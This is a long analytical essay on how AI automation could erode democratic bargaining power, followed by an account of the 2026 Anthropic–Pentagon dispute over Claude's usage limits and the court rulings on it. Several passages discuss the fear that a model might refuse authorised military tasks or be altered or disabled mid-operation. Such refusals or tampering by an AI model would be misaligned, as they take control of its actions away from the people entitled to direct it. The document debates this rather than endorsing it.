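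Researchers disagree about how easily the owners of AI will be able to move their assets between countries. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects digital know-how to be usable almost anywhere, which would leave its owners with less to fear from voters. von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, worries that data and computing power may instead resemble oil, which stays where it is. Each is right about part of the industry, since a company can copy a model to another country in hours but cannot move a data centre and its power supply. Owners who can move their assets to escape taxes have less reason to oppose elections, but only because elected governments can collect less from them.

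### What the model leaves out

In the model, the elite acts as one person. But rich people may fear their rulers more than the poor. The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that newly rich industrialists supported democracy to protect their property from the politically powerful. The owner of an AI company might support courts and elections for the same reason if a president seemed likely to seize the company.

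The forecast also leaves out culture and national history. Industrialisation cannot explain why India has been a democracy for most of its time since independence while China remains a dictatorship. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests in *Democracy by Mistake*, an essay in Asterisk, that autocrats also often "just slip up". In his 2020 study of democratisations since 1800, he found that deliberate choice could explain at most a third of them. In the rest, rulers trying to keep power weakened themselves, for example by calling an election they then lost. If he is right, cheap repression matters partly because it would let a ruler survive a mistake that would once have removed him from power.

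von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites gave people the vote, and points out that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence, because strikes and riots can threaten a government without many guns. He also quotes Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's electoral reform of 1832, who reportedly wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

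Garfinkel notes that economic growth might make very rich people mind redistribution less, since losing half of an enormous fortune would still leave them with more than they can use. But growth would also make automated police easier to afford. If both costs became trivial to the elite, its choice between them might depend on its habits and principles, which the model does not include.

The example concerns people who do not yet have the vote. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, also by Acemoglu and Robinson, considers what happens after they get it. Democracy redistributes more than the regime before it, which can give the elite a reason to stage a coup, and very unequal countries may swing between the two systems. The elite may also lose a lot by overthrowing an established democracy.

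### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people earn them money or can threaten their power. A government funded by income tax has a financial reason to build schools and roads, since educated people with jobs pay more tax. If AI did the work, the government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, and money spent on its citizens would bring no return. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that afflicts many countries rich in oil or minerals.

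Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to automate each level above. Some people object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine accept that parents may, but think governments will have no reason to pay for the schools.

In this version, the powerful can stop investing in people without having to repress them. Drago and Laine think the curse could be stronger than the one caused by oil, because oil runs out and a government with oil still needs people to run its ministries and fight its wars. They do not consider the curse inevitable, and want developers to build technology that keeps people useful and spreads control of AI widely.

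They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. In their view, the curse will be taking hold when the corporate tax share in other countries approaches those oil shares. But that share would also rise if a healthy democracy taxed AI companies heavily and spent the money on its citizens, so this measure cannot distinguish the curse from a successful response to it.

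The argument also has a gap when applied to elected governments. Politicians need votes to stay in office, and an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. Drago and Laine include voting among the reasons governments care about people, and automation would not remove that reason unless something else made elections matter less.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition will push people out of decisions even if nobody wants to exclude them. They expect companies and states that keep people in charge to fall behind those that let AI decide, and leaders who resist this change to be replaced eventually by others who accept it.

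Elections could continue, but voters' choice of government would affect less and less. Politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Legislation might become too complicated for people to follow without AI, and they might need more AI to review decisions. Police could predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. Companies that gained from automation would have more money to spend on shaping policy and public opinion.

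This forecast differs from the others because no elite has to benefit. Garfinkel assumes people remain in charge politically, and Drago and Laine expect the powerful to be human for at least a while. Kulveit and colleagues think executives and politicians could lose control as well. This could happen even if AI systems did exactly what their owners asked, since each owner might have good reasons to hand over a little more control.

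How far this goes depends on how much countries lose to their rivals by being inefficient. Companies that fall behind can go bankrupt, but countries rarely disappear because their governments are inefficient. Many democracies spend heavily on pensions, which do little for their military strength, and have survived for decades alongside states that spend less. A fast take-off would increase the competitive pressure on them, because a small disadvantage could soon leave a country far behind.

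*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like this one also assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass layoffs might instead lead voters to restrict automation while they still could, or leave companies with too few customers to pay for it. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that people who try to use politics to protect their economic position will face companies that use their wealth to influence it. That is plausible, but companies sometimes lose such fights, particularly when most voters can see how the change is hurting them.

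### Would dictatorships begin to win?

von Knebel reviewed research on why democracies arose and, separately, why they lasted. He concludes that they spread partly because they outperformed dictatorships. One study he cites found that income per person rises by about 20 per cent after a country becomes democratic. Democracies have also won a large share of their wars, and they have been better at gathering information and correcting mistakes. Soviet planners, by contrast, could not process enough information to run an economy well.

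Von Knebel thinks AI could erode each of these advantages. With good enough systems, an autocrat might manage an economy from the centre, develop technology without a free scientific community and fight without motivated soldiers. He considers the informational advantage the most likely to disappear. Some of the others were already uncertain. A study of 132 countries found that autocracies were less innovative, but other researchers have found no such link.

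AI would not solve all of an autocrat's information problems. As Boix explains, dictators struggle to know whether their supporters are sincere, because people have reason to hide what they think. Surveillance can reveal some of what people hide, but it helps less when officials falsify the figures it uses.

von Knebel sees two likely routes away from democracy. Inequality could rise until elites no longer thought elections worth their cost, or automated forces could free rulers from needing soldiers. He thinks the most stable result might resemble today's Gulf monarchies, which provide enough services to win popular support. He also mentions a possibility that points the other way. If armed drones became widely available, governments might again have reason to fear their citizens, though so would everybody else. He acknowledges that modern democracy is recent and that the small number of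 cases makes it hard to separate causes.

### Power without a bargain

In September 2026, Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI, opened the company's AI Futures blog with an essay on the concentration of power. He said the views were his own and not the company's. He argues that rulers have always had to bargain with society because they needed its people. With autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres, he writes, power "may therefore no longer require a society-wide bargain".

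Ball warns that people could be on their way to losing power even if they keep voting. Garfinkel's forecast would not account for this because he defines democracy by who can vote and whether the count is fair. A country could meet his definition for centuries after its elections stopped deciding anything important.

Drago and Laine want AI spread as widely as possible. Ball is more cautious, because he thinks a world in which any individual could easily harm millions of people would also be out of balance. He wants enough centres of power that no person, company or small group can dominate the others. Ball works for OpenAI, which could become dominant in this way, so he has a stake in the question, though his principles would also limit OpenAI.

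### What oil does to democracy

All these forecasts predict something that has never happened. The closest existing cases are countries whose governments are funded mainly by oil, and researchers disagree about what can be learned from them.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil and minerals were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and religion. He also found some support for three explanations: governments with oil money can tax people lightly and buy their support, they can spend more on internal security, and their citizens may not move into the industrial and office jobs that help people organise.

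Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil-rich countries might be undemocratic for other reasons, such as having weak states before oil was found. They used data going back as far as 1800 to test whether countries became more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. They found no such effect, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed those data in 2014, allowing the effect of oil to change around 1980. They found that after this date oil did make countries less likely to become democratic. They attribute this to governments in many developing countries taking control of their oil industries in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. This explanation makes sense because oil can free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government receives the money.

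Private companies now collect most of the income from AI, as they once did from oil. If Andersen and Ross are right, this income would free governments from relying on their citizens' taxes only once governments taxed or owned the industry on a large scale. Many people already propose such measures as a remedy for unemployment. Governments would then depend on a few companies for revenue instead of millions of workers.

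The research on oil is better evidence of why dictatorships last than of why democracies fail. Ross concluded in a 2015 review that oil tends to make authoritarian regimes more durable. Von Knebel cites work suggesting that oil-dependent countries are also more likely to return to authoritarianism after trying democracy. Neither finding shows that a long-established democracy would collapse because its revenue came from a new source.

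Some oil-rich governments still look after their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers face. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the early 1970s and had good reason to win people over. Automated policing might remove that reason. Oman's generosity also did not give its people the power to replace their ruler.

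### Norway

Norway, which remains one of the world's most democratic countries, is the best evidence that a democracy can survive a large income from oil. Men had been able to vote since 1898 and women since 1913, so the country already had experienced parties, courts and officials when drillers struck oil at the Ekofisk field in 1969. Parliament set up a fund for the oil income in 1990, and the government made its first deposit in 1996. Since 2001, a budget rule has linked how much the government may spend to the fund's expected return.

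Drago and Laine list Norway among the states that get most of their earnings from natural resources, but by their own figure oil provides only about 30 per cent of government revenue. Norwegians still work, pay high taxes and serve as conscripts. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a large source of income that requires few workers, but not what would happen if the government also stopped needing its people as workers, officials and soldiers. Norway also took 27 years to get from discovering oil to making the first deposit in its oil fund, and in a fast take-off a country might have two or three.

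### Can existing institutions hold?

Old, rich democracies have rarely failed. Boix counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, half of them in countries with an income per person below $2,500 and none in countries above $10,000. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman, 2023) finds that the share of countries that are democratic is still near its record high. Treisman attributes recent setbacks largely to low incomes and inexperienced institutions in newer democracies. An earlier draft, *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), estimated an extremely low risk of breakdown in the United States.

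These figures are less reassuring about gradual decline than about collapse. V-Dem has downgraded the United States, and it reclassified Hungary as an electoral autocracy in 2020, even though Hungary's income was well above Boix's threshold.

The record also comes entirely from countries that needed their workers. Nearly all rich democracies became rich through the work of large, educated populations, so nobody knows whether wealth or the workers' bargaining power protected their democracy. Boix gives a reason to credit wealth: rich people mind taxes less, and extreme poverty no longer drives people to revolt. Automation would test this, because it could make a country much richer while removing its workers' bargaining power.

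In the earlier example, repression cost the elite 10 and redistribution cost it 60. Suppose that overthrowing established institutions would cost it another 55. Repression would then cost 65 in total, more than redistribution, so democracy survives. Much of the extra 55 comes from judges, officers and officials who would refuse to cooperate. If automation replaced enough of them to reduce it to 30, the total would fall to 40, and the elite would gain by overthrowing the institutions. Institutions can therefore protect democracy for a long time, but only if some of the people in them remain hard to replace.

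A fast take-off would have mixed effects. It might arrive before governments had automated their police and armies, so police officers and soldiers who could refuse an illegal order would still be in their jobs. But voters would have less time to correct problems through elections. Boix expects voters to push politicians into responding to automation, provided the shock is "not too abrupt or large". In Chan and colleagues' example, a tenfold acceleration of AI progress takes less time than one term of the US House of Representatives.

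### Securing a share before it is too late

People could use the power they have now to secure an income that doesn't depend on work. Boix discusses a universal basic income but worries that it would discourage work and education, let employers pay less and turn people with steady jobs against the scheme. He prefers giving everyone some capital at birth, which a tax on robots could fund. As adults, they could spend the returns but not the capital itself.

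He recommends introducing this capital if and after AI creates a permanently unemployed class. But by then, according to the forecasts in this section, the unemployed would have much less leverage to demand it. People would do better to secure it while employers and governments still need them.

Kulveit and colleagues have a deeper objection to relying on transfers, which is that a government funded by its people depends on them, and transfers would reverse that dependence. Ownership would be safer than an annual payment, since a government could cut the payment by changing its budget but would have to seize people's property. Owners would still need courts willing to protect them.

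Alaska has tried a modest version of this, paying residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The payments have been very popular, but in 2016, when oil revenue had fallen, the governor cut them by about half. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Alaskans could respond by voting for candidates who promised larger payments, but people who had lost political influence might not have that option.

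A fast take-off would leave little time to design such a scheme after the need became obvious. Legislators could prepare one in advance and have it start automatically, for example when workers' share of national income fell below a certain level. Rapid growth would make the scheme easier to afford. If output grew tenfold, a tenth of it would equal everything the economy produces today. But owners would be richer too, and could spend more on opposing the scheme or move their models to countries with lower taxes.

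### Pensioners and political power

Retired people show that a group can have political influence without working. About three quarters of American citizens over 65 voted in 2024, compared with about half of those under 25. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts to benefits for people who retired early, and the Senate rejected the idea by 96 votes to 0.

The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the American public pension, helped to create older Americans' political influence. They had once been less politically active than younger adults. The pension gave them time, money and a benefit to defend, and politicians and pressure groups began to compete for their support. A basic income might give similar influence to people who lost their jobs to AI.

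But pensioners live in a society that still needs workers. Most of them paid into the system for decades, and younger people support pensions partly because they expect to receive one. The government also depends on soldiers and officials who have retired parents. If nobody worked, nobody would have earned a pension by paying in, and the government might depend on hardly anyone who cared about the recipients. The example shows that individuals can be powerful without being useful to the economy, but not that a whole population can.

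Pensioners also had decades to build their influence, since Social Security dates from 1935. People who lost their jobs in a fast take-off would not have that long to organise, but they might have an advantage over people who lose their jobs gradually. Slow automation could weaken one occupation after another, each too small to win an election alone. Sudden layoffs could put a majority of voters in the same position at once, while they still had savings, professional contacts and trade unions. A government facing an election in six months would have to respond to them, but a newly elected one might have years to make itself less dependent on them.

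## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use

In February 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and military contractors after the company refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models. The two sides disagreed about whether a company that builds powerful AI may rule out some government uses of it, or whether officials who answer to voters should decide. Two federal courts have reached opposite results on the government's measures, but neither had to settle that question.

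### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a version built for national security work. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person deciding. In July 2025, while those limits were in force, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

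The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model it had already delivered. It could train its models to refuse some orders, but otherwise it had to trust the Pentagon to keep the agreement.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The following January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that every new AI contract include a similar term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that legislators had not foreseen when they wrote the law.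 He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore about who had the authority to forbid these uses, rather than any proposed operation.

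### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the second implies that the military needs a product the first implies is too dangerous to use.

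Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to do so. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that was trying to dictate how the military fights. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic.

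Several days later, on 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the formal justification, a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

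Nobody disputes that the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought elsewhere. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic went much further. For example, a company that sold boots to the army would have had to stop using Claude to answer customers' emails. The Justice Department did not defend a ban that broad. Its lawyers told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

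### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September) |
| The government's motive | Decisive: it was punishing criticism | Not decisive: the risk depends on what Anthropic does |
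| Effect | Blocks Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. Michael's memo had listed the company's "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press as a reason to distrust it. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a chance to respond. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes her conclusion that the risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, an error the company could easily have corrected. By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation and instead argued that it might tamper with a future version. Lin ruled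 against Anthropic on one major claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The appeals court in Washington took the fear of tampering more seriously. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. He and Judge Neomi Rao concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would make Claude refuse tasks the military considered necessary and authorised by contract. They did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant to the risk.

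The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The one Lin applied covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers manipulation by "any person". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson still dissented. She thought Congress had hostile states in mind, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

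The majority was right that a developer decides during training what a model will refuse, and that testing may not reveal every refusal. But the government had conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The fear of unexpected refusals therefore applies to every AI supplier. It applies most to a supplier that hides its restrictions, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly which uses it would not accept.

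Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

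Lin's final ruling may come too late to matter much for the Pentagon's own systems. She had temporarily blocked the measures within a month, but in April the Washington court declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's ‘supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges weighing "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war. Lin's final ruling came exactly six months after Trump's order, when the order's phase-out period was due to end. By September, Constantin reports, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

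On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dispute has not ruined the company, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* calls this the largest sum any company has raised by listing its shares.

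### The case for the Pentagon

Voters elect the president and the Congress that funds and regulates the armed forces. If Amodei, whom nobody elected, could decide which lawful operations the military may carry out with a tool it depends on, he would control part of the country's defence policy without voters being able to remove him.

A supplier with good principles may abandon them under new management. Anthropic refused two uses that many liberals also oppose, but another company could refuse to let its AI help defend an ally, or withdraw its consent after a war had begun. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that companies may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of essential AI keeps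 control over lawful uses. Michael makes the related practical argument that many companies in the military supply chain develop weapons, so a tool they cannot use for that work is a weakness in the chain.

Michael also claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them to get an exception to the limits. A commander could not be expected to wait for such a call during an attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in military decisions beyond the usage limits, and Amodei had confirmed that he did not object to the one operation an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned.

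The government later addressed the risk of supplier interference more directly. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred AI vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves. The rule applies to every vendor, whatever it has said in public, so it meets the military's need for reliable tools without punishing a critic. This weakens the argument that blacklisting Anthropic was necessary.

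### The case for Anthropic

A company that declines a job does not set defence policy as long as the government can hire someone else. Anthropic never tried to stop other suppliers from accepting the Pentagon's terms. If the government can threaten to ruin a company for saying no, the company's consent to a contract means little, and employees who see a danger will be less likely to mention it.

Anthropic also had reason to doubt that "lawful" was enough of a limit. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Government agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. When analysts had to read such data themselves, they could follow only a limited number of people. An AI system could combine location records, purchases and public posts into a profile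 of almost everyone, and each step might be legal. Parnell's statement that mass surveillance is illegal therefore does not settle what counts as mass surveillance.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is also less firm than it sounds. As revised in 2023, it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. Parnell's assurance doesn't bind his successors. European law would give a supplier no more support, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security.

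Congress could settle much of the dispute by deciding which surveillance tasks AI may carry out and which decisions to kill must stay with people. The Pentagon's claim to speak for voters would be much stronger if it were applying such a law, and Anthropic would have less reason to write its own limits into contracts. Because no such law existed, a contract term protected Americans from a use of AI that their representatives had never debated.

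### Competition among suppliers, and with China

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other AI companies wanted the work. Hegseth told Amodei at their meeting that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. In the California case, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing how AI might be misused.

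Competition therefore protected the government from a veto by a single company, but it also limited what Anthropic could achieve by refusing, because one supplier's restrictions protect nobody if the government can buy an equally good system from a rival without them.

A fast take-off could put one company's systems years ahead of everyone else's. The Pentagon would then be unable to replace that company in seven months, and the company's refusal really would be a veto over military policy. The government would have a much stronger reason to seize the company or compel it to cooperate. Anthropic's best defence is that the Pentagon can go elsewhere, but this works only while the leading companies have similarly capable systems.

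Both sides accept that there is a race with China. Hegseth's January strategy described military AI as a race that the faster side would win. Amodei has long argued that democracies must stay ahead of China, and he supports strict controls on chip exports. The two sides disagree about which restraints a country can accept while it is racing. The Pentagon can reply to Anthropic that Chinese commanders do not have to ask a supplier's permission. On weapons, Anthropic answers that unreliable AI would endanger American troops as well as civilians, so it would not help the troops win.

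The measures against Anthropic may have reduced the United States' lead in AI. Harris and Cho raise the concern that the measures could discourage innovation, but also note that public use of Claude surged. In June the government also reportedly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, then lifted them after 18 days. Even a government that wants to beat China may be willing to weaken one of its own leading developers if others are nearly as good.

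### The narrow corridor

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) offers a way to think about a conflict in which both sides seem dangerous. It starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a narrow corridor, where state and society are strong enough to restrain each other. A country can leave the corridor by becoming a "despotic Leviathan" (the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state was Leviathan), in which the state is so capable that society cannot restrain it, or an "absent Leviathan", in which the state is too weak to govern powerful private actors.

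Acemoglu and Robinson think a country has to keep working to maintain the right balance between the state and its citizens. As the state becomes more capable, citizens have to organise better, and their demands push the state to improve. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. AI could disturb the balance by making one side much stronger before the other can respond. Bullock and colleagues fear that AGI could give governments unprecedented powers of surveillance, but also that it could spread so quickly to private actors that governments lose their authority.

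The dispute involved dangers from both state power and corporate power. According to Lin's findings, the government used a law against saboteurs to punish a critic while it was trying to remove a limit on domestic surveillance. Anthropic is worth more than a trillion dollars, its employees decide in private what its models will refuse, and its industry spends heavily on elections. Making suppliers obey every lawful order would remove one obstacle to a despotic state, but letting them choose which orders to obey would give more power to people whom voters cannot dismiss.

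In 2026, however, the danger of a state with too much power was further advanced than the danger of an absent one. The government replaced most of Anthropic's classified work within seven months, which an absent state could not have done, and the company needed judges to protect it from the government. Those judges, the press and rival companies' employees did restrain the government to some extent, as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect in a country still inside the corridor.

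### Officials' discretion

Bullock and colleagues expect AI to shift the balance through three channels, the first of which is the discretion of individual officials. The political scientist Michael Lipsky pointed out in 1980 that police officers, teachers and welfare staff effectively make policy when they decide how to apply general rules to individual cases. They can use this discretion to show mercy or refuse an improper order, but also to discriminate or take bribes, so removing it is not always a loss.

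Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can go wrong. From 2015 the government used software to look for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. It took each recipient's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would treat him as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when he was out of work, and calculate that he owed money.

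Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year by hand. Under Robodebt, the government handled up to 20,000 a week and left people to prove that they owed nothing. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people before abandoning the method in 2019. The people in charge had ignored warnings that the method was unlawful, and better software would not have changed that, although a modern AI system might well have detected the mistake in Robodebt's simple averaging.

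Anthropic's two limits concerned work in which human discretion matters most. A soldier can decide not to shoot, and an analyst can ask why she is reading a journalist's messages. If AI takes over both jobs, someone else has to be able to object. For a few months in 2026, Anthropic, a supplier, was the only outsider trying to do so.

### The structure of bureaucracy

The second channel is the way governments organise their work. In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described an early version of this change in the Netherlands, where computers had taken over most decisions about student grants and speeding fines. Discretion had passed from caseworkers to the people who designed the software. Bovens and Zouridis called the result a system-level bureaucracy.

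With advanced AI, many of those designers would work for private companies. A government that used Claude to assess asylum claims would rely on choices Anthropic's staff made in training, and nobody outside the company might know about some of them. This is a more general form of the worry that persuaded the appeals court. It is also a reason to distrust a supplier that shares all the government's aims, because neither the supplier nor the government would have much reason to tell the public how the system makes decisions.

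Governments may be slow to reorganise in this way. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used a model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department often failed to act because it had no procedure for following up. Such inefficiency gives courts and legislatures more time, though a government that feared falling behind a rival would try harder to eliminate it.

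### Democratic feedback

The third channel is how citizens tell a government it has made a mistake, through elections, complaints, lawsuits, journalism and protest. These all depend on people finding out what the government is doing. Americans learned that the Pentagon was demanding "all lawful uses" partly because Anthropic refused and argued about it in public. If every supplier had agreed privately, voters might have heard little about the terms on which the military uses AI.

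Lin's First Amendment ruling therefore matters more for democracy than the fate of one contract. It protects a supplier's right to tell the public what it has refused to do. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, but their ruling still lets the Pentagon exclude a company that has spoken out, if the Pentagon can point to a risk in the company's product.

Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping meaningful human oversight, using technologies that protect privacy, and finding new ways for citizens to take part in government. AI could help citizens take part, for example by summarising thousands of public comments that officials would otherwise ignore. AI could also let a government monitor its critics so closely that it had little need to listen to them.

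### When every law is enforced

Samuel Hammond, one of the three authors, had earlier written about both Leviathans in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothes. People could abandon their old ideas about privacy, protect themselves with lead underwear and thicker walls, or create a powerful state to inspect everyone's glasses. An agreement not to use the glasses would fail because each person would gain by cheating.

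Hammond thinks AI is already becoming a tool of this kind, since it can extract information from signals people do not know they are giving off. He expects dangerous misuse to be rare. But a few terrorists were enough to change security at every airport after the attacks of September 2001, and he fears that more and more public places could end up with similar security. He concludes that an intelligence explosion would put liberal democracy on a "knife edge" between an AI-powered surveillance state and the collapse of the state into private organisations. He favours speeding up defensive technology, rather than stopping AI, so that people can protect themselves without a surveillance state.

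Hammond has also argued that perfect enforcement of existing law would be oppressive. Legislators wrote most laws knowing that police would catch only some offenders. If speeding carries a $200 fine and police catch one offence in a hundred, a driver who speeds once a day would pay about $730 a year on average. With perfect detection, he would pay $73,000 a year under the same law.

Consistent enforcement can be fairer, because police who catch one speeding driver in a hundred can choose whom to stop, and may choose unfairly. Legislators could also reduce the fine to $2, so that drivers paid no more in total under perfect enforcement than before. But they would have to revise many other penalties, and repeal laws that people tolerate only because nobody enforces them, however fast the technology advanced. Until they had finished, a government could find an offence committed by almost anyone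 it disliked.

A promise to follow the law would then restrain a government much less than it does now. A prosecutor with perfect information about everyone could act lawfully in every case and still ruin only the government's opponents. "All lawful uses" would permit this unless another rule prevented it, such as the constitutional ban on selective prosecution for political reasons. Defendants have always found that ban hard to invoke because they need evidence of how the government treated other people.

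### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a state suppress dissent comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems. They compared 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

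Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the three months after unrest in their area. The economists used the weather to test whether the technology reduced unrest, because weather affects how likely people are to protest and officials cannot control it. A direct comparison of places with more and less of the technology would have been misleading, since the places that bought most were those where people had protested. In areas that had bought more of it, weather that favoured protest led to a smaller increase in unrest.

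The purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won these contracts produced about 49 per cent more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary customers, and were more likely to export. The economists conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other. This counts against the hope that repression will hold back a country's technology, at least when the police want to buy that technology.

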